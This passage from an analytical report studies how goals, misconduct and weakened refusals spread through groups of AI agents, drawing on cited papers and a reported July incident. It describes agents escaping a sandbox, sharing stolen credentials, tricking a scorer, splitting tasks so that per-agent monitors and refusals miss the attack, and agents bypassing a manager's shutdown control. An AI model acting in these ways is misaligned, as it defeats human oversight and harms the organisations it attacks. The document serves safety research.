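A warning or a filter can catch a message that states its purpose, but *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied influence through messages that don't state theirs. Language models have odd associations between unrelated things. For example, a model told to love a certain three-digit number may become more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The experimenters tried all 1,000 such numbers on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and picked those that most increased the chance of it naming each of ten animals. They told the first of six agents in a line to love one of these numbers, had each agent talk to the next, and then asked all six about animals. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal linked to that number.

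The last agent named the lion about three times as often as a model that had had no conversation, but talking about any number changes what a model says about animals. Compared with conversations about random numbers, conversations about the selected numbers made the first agent name the lion 20 times as often on average, and the sixth agent twice as often. Across the ten animals, the average effect on the sixth agent ranged from none to about double, and it was statistically significant for only three animals.

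Effects on honesty were much smaller. In a line of three agents, Weckbecker and colleagues compared numbers associated with true answers with numbers associated with common misconceptions. The difference in accuracy was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. The number conversations all left the third agent 4 or 5 points less accurate than a model with neutral instructions, so the distraction reduced accuracy far more than the hidden association did.

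This doesn't meet the definition of goal adoption, because the later agents acquire a slight bias rather than an objective, and they don't learn that anyone wants them to prefer lions or give false answers. The association is also specific to a model, so mixing models in a team should interrupt the effect. The result still matters for monitoring, because a reviewer who reads every message would see only agents discussing a number.

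### Inheriting a misaligned course of action

An agent can also pick up a harmful goal from unfinished work. Long-running agents write a summary when their context fills up, and a new session continues from that summary. If the summary presents a forbidden shortcut as the agreed plan, the agent may take the shortcut in the new session even though no one tried to persuade it.

Some researchers have proposed testing for this directly. They would give a normally well-behaved model a task history in which misconduct, such as sabotaging a research project, has already begun, and present the history as the model's own. The model could continue the sabotage, ignore it and do the legitimate work, or correct and report it. Further versions would put the misconduct in a handover note, a memory file, code comments, messages from other agents or a web page, to find out which of these a model is most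 likely to follow.

A vaccine gives an agent a false record of good conduct, and in the chemistry laboratory such a record was often enough to change what the agent did next. A false record of misconduct might work just as well. The July coordinator received something like this when PHASEONE10841 sent it findings and unfinished projects, and the coordinator continued the research into tricking the scorer.

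The mind-virus chain includes a simple test of whether agents inherit goals, because each infected agent starts a new session with a goal it doesn't remember accepting. Agents were much more likely to pass on a goal they found in SOUL.md than one they found elsewhere. An agent can also reject the goal, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did when it deleted the planted instructions from its own file and warned its partner about them.

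Invented histories are hard to make convincing. A model may notice that it did not write the earlier steps and behave well because it suspects a test, or it may continue them as role-play. Running the same task with and without the misconduct in the history would help show whether the history caused the sabotage, since a model that also sabotages the project from a clean start did not get that goal from the history.

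### Do ambitious goals spread more readily?

Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they started from. An ambitious goal needs more computing power, skill and access, so an agent that has one is more likely to get stuck working alone and look for help. Within a group, an agent with a more ambitious goal seeks more influence, so it will try harder to recruit. When monitoring or a routine clean-up breaks up such groups, the survivors will be the most persistent and covert, and he expects these to be the more ambitious ones too.

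As Anderson notes, the July agents looked for one another mainly after getting stuck. But they got stuck because many of their tasks were impossible. An agent with a modest goal is just as likely to look for help if a missing file or a broken test blocks it. Anderson's prediction depends on such obstacles becoming rarer as agents improve, so that mostly agents with ambitious goals still need help.

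In the chains that lost their content, the planted ideas of AI supremacy and national dominance became milder as agents reworded them, which is the opposite of the drift Anderson expects. AI supremacy also spread less readily than affection for whales, but this may be because it was more harmful as well as more ambitious, and models are trained to refuse harm. Anderson expects agents with bigger plans to recruit more, but the experimenters told every infected agent to spread its idea, which removes that advantage. He says it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread better when the number of attempts is equal.

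Selection for persistence has better support, since the planted messages that survived best were those with strict instructions to copy them exactly. But one of these was an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, so a message can persist without an ambitious goal. Anderson also cites the return of the July message board after OpenAI had cleared the original, but agents facing a common obstacle is probably a better explanation than the survival of one group.

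The incident is mixed evidence, as he acknowledges, because the agents kept to the unambitious aim of passing a test, although their methods escalated from asking for hints to breaking into a company. A fair test would give agents harmless goals of different sizes, such as fixing one file or redesigning a whole project, without telling them to recruit anyone, and count how often they tried to and how often they succeeded.

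### Why the July goal held when planted goals fade

Over 90 per cent of the agents that had been on the July board for at least four hours joined the attack, a higher rate than most planted goals achieve against current models. The biggest difference is probably that the July goal was useful to the agents that adopted it, since knowledge of the scorer might help an agent stuck on an impossible exercise to pass. Promoting AI supremacy does not help a coding agent with its task. The July agents' tasks also drove them to the board, whereas in the mind-virus chain having a task protected agents by distracting them from the planted goal.

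The July messages also looked nothing like an attack. Sonnet rejected the planted instructions partly because it recognised the pattern of a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Agents on the board were reading working credentials and tested methods, which they could try for themselves, and they reposted them because they were useful. A warning about self-spreading ideas might not have covered such messages. Anderson suggests that the planted ideas may have spread weakly in the laboratory partly because it is hard to invent the kind of idea that would arise and spread in a real group of agents.

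New agents could read the original messages on the shared board long after they were posted, so the content did not have to survive ten retellings, as it did in a chain. If one agent failed to pass a message on, the others could still read it. The agents also had days to work, compared with 30 turns for the coding team. Most agents on the board ran on OpenAI's internal model, which was unusually persistent.

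Selection also exaggerates the contrast between the experiments and the July attack. Researchers report average rates that include their failures, while the July attack became known because it succeeded. The 90 per cent figure also leaves out the many agents that never used the board. The experimental rates would be higher if they included only the planted goals that spread best and the agents that had already shown an interest in them.

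An experiment closer to July would plant a working but forbidden shortcut on a board shared by agents, some with solvable tasks and some with impossible ones. If only the stuck agents took the shortcut, its usefulness would explain most of the spread. If agents that could finish honestly also took it, peer influence would be the more likely cause. The experimenter could then replace some agents with ones that always refuse, to find out how many it takes to change what the rest do.

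## Do groups of agents do things their members would refuse alone?

Adding refusing agents to a group helps only if they still refuse once they are in it. They might not if each agent sees only part of the task and so has no reason to refuse. They might also see enough to object, but judge the task differently because each has a role in a team. The July attack was closer to the second case, since agents could read about it on the board and often wrote that it was out of scope. Nobody knows how many of them would have refused it alone.

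Anderson argues more generally that safety is often "non-compositional", meaning that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have, and may have dangerous abilities that none of them has. It is easy to accept that this can happen, but harder to establish how often it does, because that requires knowing what each agent would have done alone.

Agents often fail to refuse hazardous tasks even when they work alone. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) tested six recent models on 49 such tasks with no other agent involved, and even the most cautious, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused only 59 per cent. A low refusal rate in a group is therefore weak evidence that being in the group made the agents more compliant. In *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, agents seldom refused openly malicious tasks, and some carried out actions they had flagged as possibly malicious.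 These low refusal rates match earlier findings, according to the paper, so the group may not have caused them.

### When no agent sees the whole task

*Task decomposition* means splitting a task into parts for different agents. Orchestrators do this all the time for good reasons, but it can hide what the parts are for.

In an early demonstration, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that usually complies but often lacks the skill. A simulated adversary divided each job between the two, giving the capable model only requests it had no reason to refuse. For comparison, each model also tried the job alone, either from a single prompt or by doing all the parts itself. For each model alone, the table shows the better of these two results.

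| Task | Weaker model alone | Capable model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw (Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus) | 3% | 0% | 43% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings (Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3) | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| Hacking scripts (Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus) | 11% | 2% | 22% |

Opus's refusals worked as its developer intended. It nearly always refused openly harmful requests, and it never produced the flawed code on its own, even when the adversary split the job into parts. The adversary also needed a second model willing to do what Opus would not. These pairs therefore did something that one member would refuse and the other could not do well, which is different from a group doing what every member would refuse.

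The size of the gain depended on the pair. Mistral 7B, another weak model, succeeded at the code task 24 per cent of the time alone and 50 per cent with Opus, while Llama 2 13B, a smaller version of the Llama model in the table, reached only 4 per cent with Opus. A language model wrote the code and script problems and GPT-4 graded the answers, but grading errors would not easily explain a jump as large as that from 3 to 43 per cent.

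In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, the agents doing the work were all instances of Claude. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). According to the law firm Paul, Weiss's summary of Anthropic's findings (*Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*), the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation.

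The attackers kept Claude from refusing by splitting the work among Claude subagents so that each part looked harmless. According to Anderson, this also defeated Anthropic's monitoring until the company noticed the campaign. He cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors that follow one agent at a time fail against this kind of attack. Training each subagent to refuse more firmly would not help much, because an agent can't refuse a harm it can't notice. A monitor that reads all the parts together is more likely to detect the attack.

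But missing information doesn't fully explain why Claude took part. Anderson reports that Claude also split up the work, and the instance that did so must have seen more of the campaign than the subagents did. That instance may have gone along because the attackers had deceived Claude about who they were and what the work was for. Anthropic's account doesn't include a comparison with an undivided request, so we can't tell how much splitting the work added to the effect of the deception.

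Jones and colleagues' pairs could also do something that neither member could do alone. It is less clear whether copies of one model can do more as a group. Anderson reports that in Anthropic's tests, groups of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as agents working separately when both used the same amount of text. He expects groups to do better in real attacks, where they can act in parallel before defenders respond.

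### The same model alone and in an organisation

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility, that agents judge a task differently when they have a role. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic. They gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to teams of agents running on the same model, with no attacker. In each task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one.

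In ten of the tasks, a consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies or individuals. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits, and according to its data, it earns most from poorer and minority customers who refinance often and pay late fees. The agents had roles such as research director or cost analyst and emailed one another, and one of them wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the roles and instructions to simulate a discussion among them before writing.

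A language model graded each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The business rubric came from consulting competitions, and the ethics criteria were adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software, which the researchers ran and scored. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which false stories drew more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients should receive expensive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

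With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations of agents did better on business and worse on ethics than a single agent. In the consultancy tasks, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on the seven-point ethics scale. It refused more often, and refusals received full marks, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. About a fifth of the difference came from organisations refusing less often, and the rest from their more harmful proposals. In one pair of examples from the bank task, the single agent declined to target vulnerable customers and suggested a fairer lending strategy, while the organisation proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and documenting a defence for regulators.

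Human raters, who were crowdworkers rather than ethicists, confirmed the direction of the result. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave a sample of proposals average ethics scores of 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for organisations, a somewhat smaller gap than the automatic grader's 0.85 and 0.42.

Groups came closest to doing things their members would refuse alone when the researchers told agents outright to ignore ethics. In the sepsis task, single agents still consistently refused to send patients home when this would endanger their lives, while organisations were more willing to put costs first.

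Shen and colleagues read the agents' transcripts to find out why. Agents with a broad role often raised ethical concerns, but agents with a narrow job, such as making financial projections, did the work without objecting. When one agent proposed something unethical, others tended to add caveats rather than reject it, and agents stopped emailing those that refused. In one run of the news task, an agent had written its own balanced ranking method, but when another agent asked it to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation, it did so without comment.

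Both kinds of failure therefore occur in the same organisations. The agent making projections may not have seen the harm, while the agent that approved the misinformation strategy had evidently thought about balance. The transcripts suggest these causes, but we can't tell from them how much each contributed.

The gap was also large for Claude Sonnet 4, but it nearly disappeared for Claude Opus 4.5 in two of three settings. The table shows how much lower organisations scored on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

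| Setting | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

In the news task, Opus 4.5 was more cautious than Opus 4.1 both alone and in an organisation, so the gap between the two settings stayed the same. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, showed no clear gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even alone, so its score had little room to fall, and GPT-5 mini often failed to send emails in the right format. When the researchers instead graded the OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, differences appeared in only some scenarios.

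### Mixing scrupulous and unscrupulous agents

Shen and colleagues also generated 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents. The share of agents with ordinary instructions ranged from none to all, and the rest had instructions to ignore ethics. As the share of ordinary agents increased, ethics scores rose and business scores fell. The shape of the organisation made little difference.

Adding even a few unscrupulous agents lowered an organisation's ethics score without a matching gain for the business. The best trade-offs between ethics and business results usually came from organisations whose agents all had the same kind of instructions. Scores changed with the mix of agents, so a scrupulous minority made some difference, but it did not turn an unscrupulous organisation into a good one.

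This does not quite test refusing agents among compliant ones, because all the agents with ordinary instructions could still go along with a harmful proposal, as organisations made up entirely of such agents often did. Jones and colleagues combined a refusing model with a compliant one, but their adversary decided which model did what, so the refusing model had no chance to influence the other. Neither study shows how many firm refusers a team needs.

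### Are role prompts to blame?

The gap might come from the prompts that assign roles rather than from working in a group. An agent told it is a cost analyst might leave out ethics even if it worked alone. Listing the roles for the single agent only partly addresses this, because an agent that plays every role still sees the whole problem.

In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared sending harmful requests directly to a model with sending them through a planning agent to an executing agent. The second setup also reworded the request, gave the planner a chance to refuse, and told the executing agent that the planner had approved the task. Together, these changes raised compliance from 9 to 39 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, left it unchanged for GPT-4o mini, and lowered it from 18 to 9 per cent for Claude Haiku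 4.5. Telling the executing agent to judge the task independently sharply reduced compliance.

One sentence in a prompt can therefore cause much of what looks like a group effect, and some groups are safer than their members. But Liu and colleagues used small models that wrote text without acting on it, and their automatic grader labelled more responses as compliant than two other graders did. Their experiment is more useful for identifying what can confound a comparison between groups and individuals than for predicting how a working team behaves.

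Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied working teams in more detail. They had also taken part in Shen and colleagues' study, so this is a follow-up, not an independent replication. In their version of the sepsis task, a project manager divided the programming among eight coders. The program had to decide whether to treat each of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The agents' two goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of the sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. These goals conflict because treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500, so treating only the 27 patients needed to meet the first goal brings the average to $1,445.

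The teams caught fewer cases than single agents, and the researchers attribute much of the difference to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because everyone shares it. It could keep coders from running the complete program and finding out that it missed patients. Coders who did find out might ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Developers often want agents to stay within their assigned jobs, but here that left nobody responsible for the patients.

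The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety goals with a safety lead, a coder whose job covered the whole system and who had authority to change any file. Teams with both did about as well as single agents. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system was not enough, and neither reviews by other agents nor reviews focused on safety reliably brought teams up to the level of single agents.

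The objection about role prompts is therefore partly right, but the gap isn't just an artefact of the laboratory, because companies that deploy teams of agents also have to divide the work. To separate the effect of the role from that of the group, researchers could give one agent a coder's narrow role and the full information, then run it with and without other agents. If it overlooked the missed patients just as often alone, its narrow role would explain the failure.

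### Does the problem disappear with stronger models?

Some evidence suggests that weak models are responsible for these gaps. Two of the gaps found with Opus 4.1 nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding systems, with subagents of different strengths. It measured how often a forged record led an agent to give a wrong answer to a question it answered correctly alone. With subagents of the same tier as the main agent, the rate was at most 2 per cent in each of three sets of runs. With weaker subagents, the rates were 11, 24 and 61 per cent. This weakness is realistic because companies can save money by using cheaper subagents, although a wrong answer is not the same as an act the agent would have refused.

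Srinivasan and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. In the sepsis task, teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 caught about 5 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent. The gap was 35 points for the newer Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7. For Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, it was 59 points, or about 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap didn't grow steadily with capability, since Sonnet 4.6 lost only about 1 point. A large gap may also partly reflect how careful a model is when it works alone.

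On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. So a stronger model doesn't guarantee a safer team, and a good result on one task doesn't predict the result on another.

### Agents that accept shutdown alone but not together

Even ideal agents, with no role prompts and no reasoning errors, can behave worse together than alone. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves this for *corrigibility*, which means accepting correction and shutdown by humans.

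They start with one agent that can act, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. Acting has some value u, which the human knows but the agent does not, and switching off is worth 0. The agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as either alternative:

$$U(\text{wait}) \;\ge\; \max\{U(\text{act}),\,U(\text{off})\}$$

Waiting is useful because the human will probably block a harmful action. But the human sometimes makes mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough will prefer to decide for itself. If the agent's beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the human is, the agent is corrigible exactly when

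$$|\mu| \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

In other words, it defers when it is uncertain enough compared with how good or bad it expects the action to be.

When there are several agents, each takes the others' choices into account. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no agent expects to do better by changing only its own. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others had switched off. The group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and, in every equilibrium, each agent finds waiting at least as good as its alternatives.

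The main step of the argument asks what agent 1 should do if agent 2 is going to act anyway. Let f(u₁, u₂) be the value when both act. Agent 2's action alone is worth u₂, so agent 1 adds

$$z = f(u_1,u_2) - u_2$$

Agent 1 will wait only if its beliefs about z, rather than u₁, pass the test above. If the values of the two actions add together, z equals u₁, so individually corrigible agents form a corrigible group, however many there are. If the actions affect each other's value, an agent's beliefs can pass the test for u₁ but fail it for z.

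In Agrawal and colleagues' example, two agents at one firm each control an advertising campaign, and a manager can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with σ and β both equal to 1. Since 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5, each agent would wait if it were alone. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, and their joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. For agent 1, z is then 0.4(u₁ − u₂), which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The smaller variance lowers the limit to 0.16, which is below the mean, so agent 1 no longer waits if agent 2 launches.

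The table gives the value that each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 expects 0.39 and agent 2 expects 0.40. But agent 1 can raise what it expects to 0.41 by launching, because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which agent 1 thinks would lose money. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 does better by launching too. Both then bypass the manager and expect to do worse than if they had both waited. This is the only equilibrium in which neither chooses at random.

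The margins here are very small, and both agents started close to the limit. Agrawal and colleagues say they found the same failure with many other ways of combining the actions. The failure can also happen when the agents agree. If running both campaigns brought a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expected 0.4 from its own campaign would wait when alone but launch if the other agent did, because the total of 0.55 is over the limit.

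The proof shows that training each agent to defer can't guarantee that the group will defer, but it doesn't show how often real groups will fail this way. Language models don't choose by calculating expected values, and the proof assumes that an agent can override the human's off switch. A firm could prevent this failure by making launches impossible without the manager's approval.

The agents in the model also choose at the same time and can't communicate. An earlier version of the paper illustrates why this matters with an example in which two nations' AI systems respond to a cyber threat. If both systems wait for human approval, each nation gets 6, and if both act at once, each gets 3. If only one system acts at once, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that communication could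 help agents settle on waiting, but an agent could promise to wait and then act.

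## Under what conditions does a refusal stop a joint action?

One agent's refusal can stop a joint action if the others can't proceed without that agent. It rarely stops the action if hundreds of others are able to take over. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how easily the group can replace the refuser, whether others were waiting for it to move first, how many agents come across the goal, and whether agents tend to refuse together. Simple calculations can isolate each condition and show roughly how many refusals would stop the action, but they leave out too much to predict what real agents will do.

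### How many agents does the action need?

Suppose any one of 700 agents could carry out a harmful action alone, such as posting a stolen password. Each refuses with probability p, and their decisions are independent, so knowing what one agent decides tells us nothing about the rest. With N agents, the chance that at least one complies is

$$1 - p^{N} = 1 - 0.99^{700} \approx 0.999$$

An agent that refuses 99 per cent of the time looks reliable when it works alone. In a group of 700 such agents, an average of seven comply, and the action needs only one. The chance that any of them complies falls to 1 per cent only if each agent complies about once in 70,000 occasions.

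Now suppose an action needs all ten members of a team, and each refuses with a probability of only 0.1. The action goes ahead if nobody refuses:

$$(1-p)^{n} = 0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

Each of these agents complies nine times out of ten, yet the team fails to act about two-thirds of the time. We can therefore infer little about a group's safety from its agents' refusal rate unless we know how many agents the action needs.

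Both calculations assume that each agent decides once, that nobody asks again, and that refusers do nothing more. If refusers may also warn people, large numbers can help them, because alerting a human is also something one agent can do alone. If each of 700 agents independently had a 1 per cent chance of sending a warning, at least one warning would be almost certain. But Wijk and colleagues found no warnings in about 1,300 transcripts from July. Either the rate was far below 1 per cent or the agents' decisions were not independent, and probably both.

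### How easily can others replace the refuser?

Most real tasks need several contributions, and more than one agent could make each of them. *Substitutability* is the degree to which another agent can do what a refusing agent declined to do. To put a number on it, suppose an action has m parts, and whoever organises it can offer each part to s candidates in turn. A part fails only if all its candidates refuse, so the action goes ahead with probability

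$$(1 - p^{s})^{m}$$

The stolen password example has one part with 700 candidates, and the team of ten has ten parts with one candidate each. The table shows the chance that a ten-part action goes ahead.

| Chance that each agent refuses | 1 candidate per part | 2 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 90% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
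| 50% | 0.1% | 6% | 73% | 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1.4% | 95% |

One spare candidate per part undoes most of the effect of a 10 per cent refusal rate. Even agents that refuse nine times out of ten can't prevent the action if the organiser has 50 candidates for each part. The formula assumes that asking more agents has no drawback for the organiser, but in practice every further request takes time and gives another agent the chance to raise an alarm.

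Substitutability is high for discoveries, because once one agent makes a discovery, all the others can use it. The July agents often made the same discovery separately. OpenAI reports that on 9 July one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, and that a second agent did so independently later that night. Two days later an agent published a way to run one command while appearing to run another, and within half an hour a different agent had worked out its own way to do this. If either of these two agents had refused, the technique would probably have reached the board almost as soon.

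Even when a job is formally assigned to one agent, another agent may be able to do it. The agent that restored a shared file after the file's owner stopped responding could do so because it had its own copy.

A refusal is most effective at a step that has no substitute, such as one that needs a rare skill, a private credential or someone's approval. In one case, agents wanted to swap impossible target programs for easier ones. They had to build a new version, load it into the package store's cache and get the system to fetch it from there. They built and loaded the programs, but the investigators never saw them complete the last step. The plan stalled because nobody could do that step, and it would also have stalled if the only agent able to do it had refused.

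### Does it matter which agents refuse?

So far, each agent has decided without looking at the others. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied choices that depend on how many people have already made them, such as joining a strike or walking out of a boring lecture. He defined a person's *threshold* for joining a riot as the proportion of the group they would have to see join first. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. An instigator has a threshold of zero, and someone who would never join has a threshold of 100 per cent.

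In Granovetter's example, one person in a crowd of 100 will riot unprompted, one will riot after seeing one other person do so, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The instigator breaks a window, each new rioter brings in the next, and all 100 end up rioting. If someone with a threshold of two replaces the person with a threshold of one, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, which is why he warns against inferring people's dispositions from what a group does.

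If r(t) is the share of the group that is active at time t, and F(x) is the share with a threshold of x or lower, then

$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)]$$

Participation stops growing when F(r) = r, where r is the share of agents already taking part and F(r) is the share willing to take part at that level. Suppose ten of 100 agents would start an attack unprompted and the other ninety would join once five are active. The number that take part then depends heavily on which agents refuse. If the ten starters refuse, no one takes part, but if ten of the others refuse instead, ninety agents still do.

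| Refusers | Agents that start | Agents that end up taking part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 |
| 20 of the 90 followers | 10 | 80 |
| 5 of the 10 starters | 5 | 95 |
| 6 of the 10 starters | 4 | 4 |

If twenty followers refuse, only those twenty stay out of the attack, but if six starters refuse, all ninety followers stay out too. The position of the agents that refuse therefore matters more than their number. Almost the whole effect comes from the sixth refusal, because the attack still reaches 95 agents when only five starters refuse.

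It is hard to know beforehand which agents will start, so a developer can't easily rely on placing a few refusers among them. If each agent independently has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least six of the ten starters refuse is below 1 per cent. At 50 per cent, it is only 38 per cent. Real starters are also likely to be the agents least inclined to refuse, since they act without any encouragement.

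The result is also fragile because, with four agents active, a single new starter would bring in all ninety followers. OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and in a system like that, each new batch could restart a stalled attack.

The calculation also assumes that every agent can see how many others are active, that thresholds stay fixed and that no agent drops out. A refuser affects the others only by being missing from the count. An agent that argued against the attack might also raise the others' thresholds, but this version of the model leaves that out.

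### How many must refuse before a goal stops spreading?

When agents pass a goal on through separate conversations, the calculation resembles the one for an infectious disease. Let c be the number of agents that each adopter contacts, q the chance that a contact adopts the goal if it is not a refuser, and r the share of agents that always refuse. On average, each adopter then produces

$$R = c \cdot q \cdot (1-r)$$

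new adopters. If R is below 1, each generation of adopters is smaller than the last on average and the spread dies out. For that, r must exceed 1 − 1/(cq). With 20 contacts and a 0.5 chance of adoption, each adopter would produce ten more if nobody refused, so more than 90 per cent of agents have to refuse.

| Contacts (c) | Chance of adoption (q) | New adopters per agent if nobody refuses | Share that must refuse |
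|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 90% |
| 1,199 | 0.01 | 12 | 92% |
| 1,199 | 0.5 | about 600 | 99.8% |

R also falls, without adding refusers, if all agents become more sceptical, which reduces q, or have fewer others to talk to, which reduces c. If each agent contacted only one other, a goal that half of them accepted would die out without any dedicated refusers. In the mind-virus experiments, agents with a planted goal in their character file passed it on in 55 per cent of meetings. At that rate, each agent with the goal needs to meet about two new partners for the goal to persist.

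Harm can still occur when R is below 1. One initial adopter leads on average to 1/(1 − R) adopters in all, counting itself, which is ten when R is 0.9. The goal can also die out when R is above 1, because the first few adopters may happen to persuade nobody. If the number that each adopter persuades follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, the goal dies out about 42 per cent of the time.

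The last two rows of the table show the case where everyone reads the same channel. One message on a board with 1,200 users can reach the other 1,199, so c is about 60 times as large as in the example with 20 contacts. Even if only one reader in a hundred would adopt the goal, stopping the spread requires 92 per cent of agents to refuse.

The formula is less accurate here, because it assumes that every adopter reaches new agents. On a board, the second adopter's message goes to the same readers as the first one's, so the number of adopters can't keep multiplying by 600. Repeated messages matter instead, because an agent that doesn't adopt the goal on first reading may do so later. If each reading independently gives an agent a 10 per cent chance of adopting the goal, ten readings raise the chance to 65 per cent.

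A shared channel also removes a refusing agent's power to block a message, which it has when agents pass messages along a line. On a message board, the refusing agent would have to get the original message removed, or persuade readers to ignore it, to have a comparable effect.

### What if all the copies decide alike?

Independence is least plausible for copies of one model, which share the same training and often the same instructions. If the choices of all 700 copies were perfectly correlated, so that they all refused with a probability of 0.99 and otherwise all complied, the chance that any agent complies would fall from 99.9 per cent to 1 per cent. The average number of compliant agents would still be seven, but the actual number would be either none or 700.

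Mixing models gives results in between. Suppose the 700 agents come from five unrelated models, with 140 copies of each, and the copies of each model refuse together with probability 0.99.

| Composition of the group | Chance that any agent complies | Typical number if any comply | Chance that at least 200 comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 independent agents | 99.9% | 7 | almost 0 |
| Five models, 140 copies each | 4.9% | 140 | 0.1% |
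| One model, 700 copies | 1% | 700 | 1% |

If one agent can do the damage, mixing models raises the risk, because each extra model is another that might fail to refuse. The risk also grows quickly if one model is less likely to refuse than the rest. If four of the five models refuse with a probability of 0.99 and the fifth with only 0.7, the chance that at least one complies rises to 33 per cent. If the damage takes hundreds of agents, mixing models lowers the risk, because several models have to fail at once.

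Correlation between agents' decisions is also harmful when an action needs everyone's agreement. In the team of ten, where each agent refuses with a probability of 0.1, the action goes ahead 35 per cent of the time if the agents decide independently. If all ten always decide alike, it goes ahead 90 per cent of the time, because nine of the ten decisions add nothing. Using different models is therefore most useful where one refusal is enough to stop the action, for example when the models are reviewers that must approve a step before it happens.

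Anderson similarly recommends that the model monitoring a group of agents always differ from the models it watches, and ideally come from a different family, though he says using a different family is less common. He worries about "sudden turns", in which one copy misbehaves in a particular situation and many others soon do the same. A shared environment could trigger this without any messages between agents. If some feature of a company's central code repository led a model to misbehave, every copy working there could do so at once.

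The same reasoning applies to controls that aren't AI models. OpenAI now argues for several independent safeguards against each kind of attack, so that a group of agents has to get past all of them. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, an attack gets through once in a thousand attempts when the failures are independent, but once in ten when a shared flaw makes all three fail together.

Complete correlation is an extreme assumption, because copies of a model can read different messages and sample different answers. A more serious problem is that a single refusal rate can average over situations in which the model behaves very differently. A model might refuse 99 per cent of harmful requests in ordinary tests and almost none when its task is impossible and its peers are already attacking. If hundreds of copies are in that situation together, the 99 per cent figure is no guide to how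 many will refuse.

### How well do these calculations fit the July incident?

The July attack was much closer to the case in which one agent is enough than to the case in which everyone has to agree. A few agents made the discoveries that the rest relied on. One of them, 38148c, found both the credentials and the first way in. A refusal by 38148c alone would certainly have changed how the attack started, but it would probably have delayed the attack rather than prevented it. Exposed credentials were not hard to find. In May, agents in an unrelated training run had found six Hugging Face tokens that users had left in public. On 11 July, an agent also found a separate flaw that leaked data from the servers' memory.

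The jump in participation on 11 July looks like a group crossing a threshold, but it also followed the discovery of a working method. In Granovetter's terms, the discovery may have lowered the agents' thresholds, so the same number of active peers was enough to make them join.

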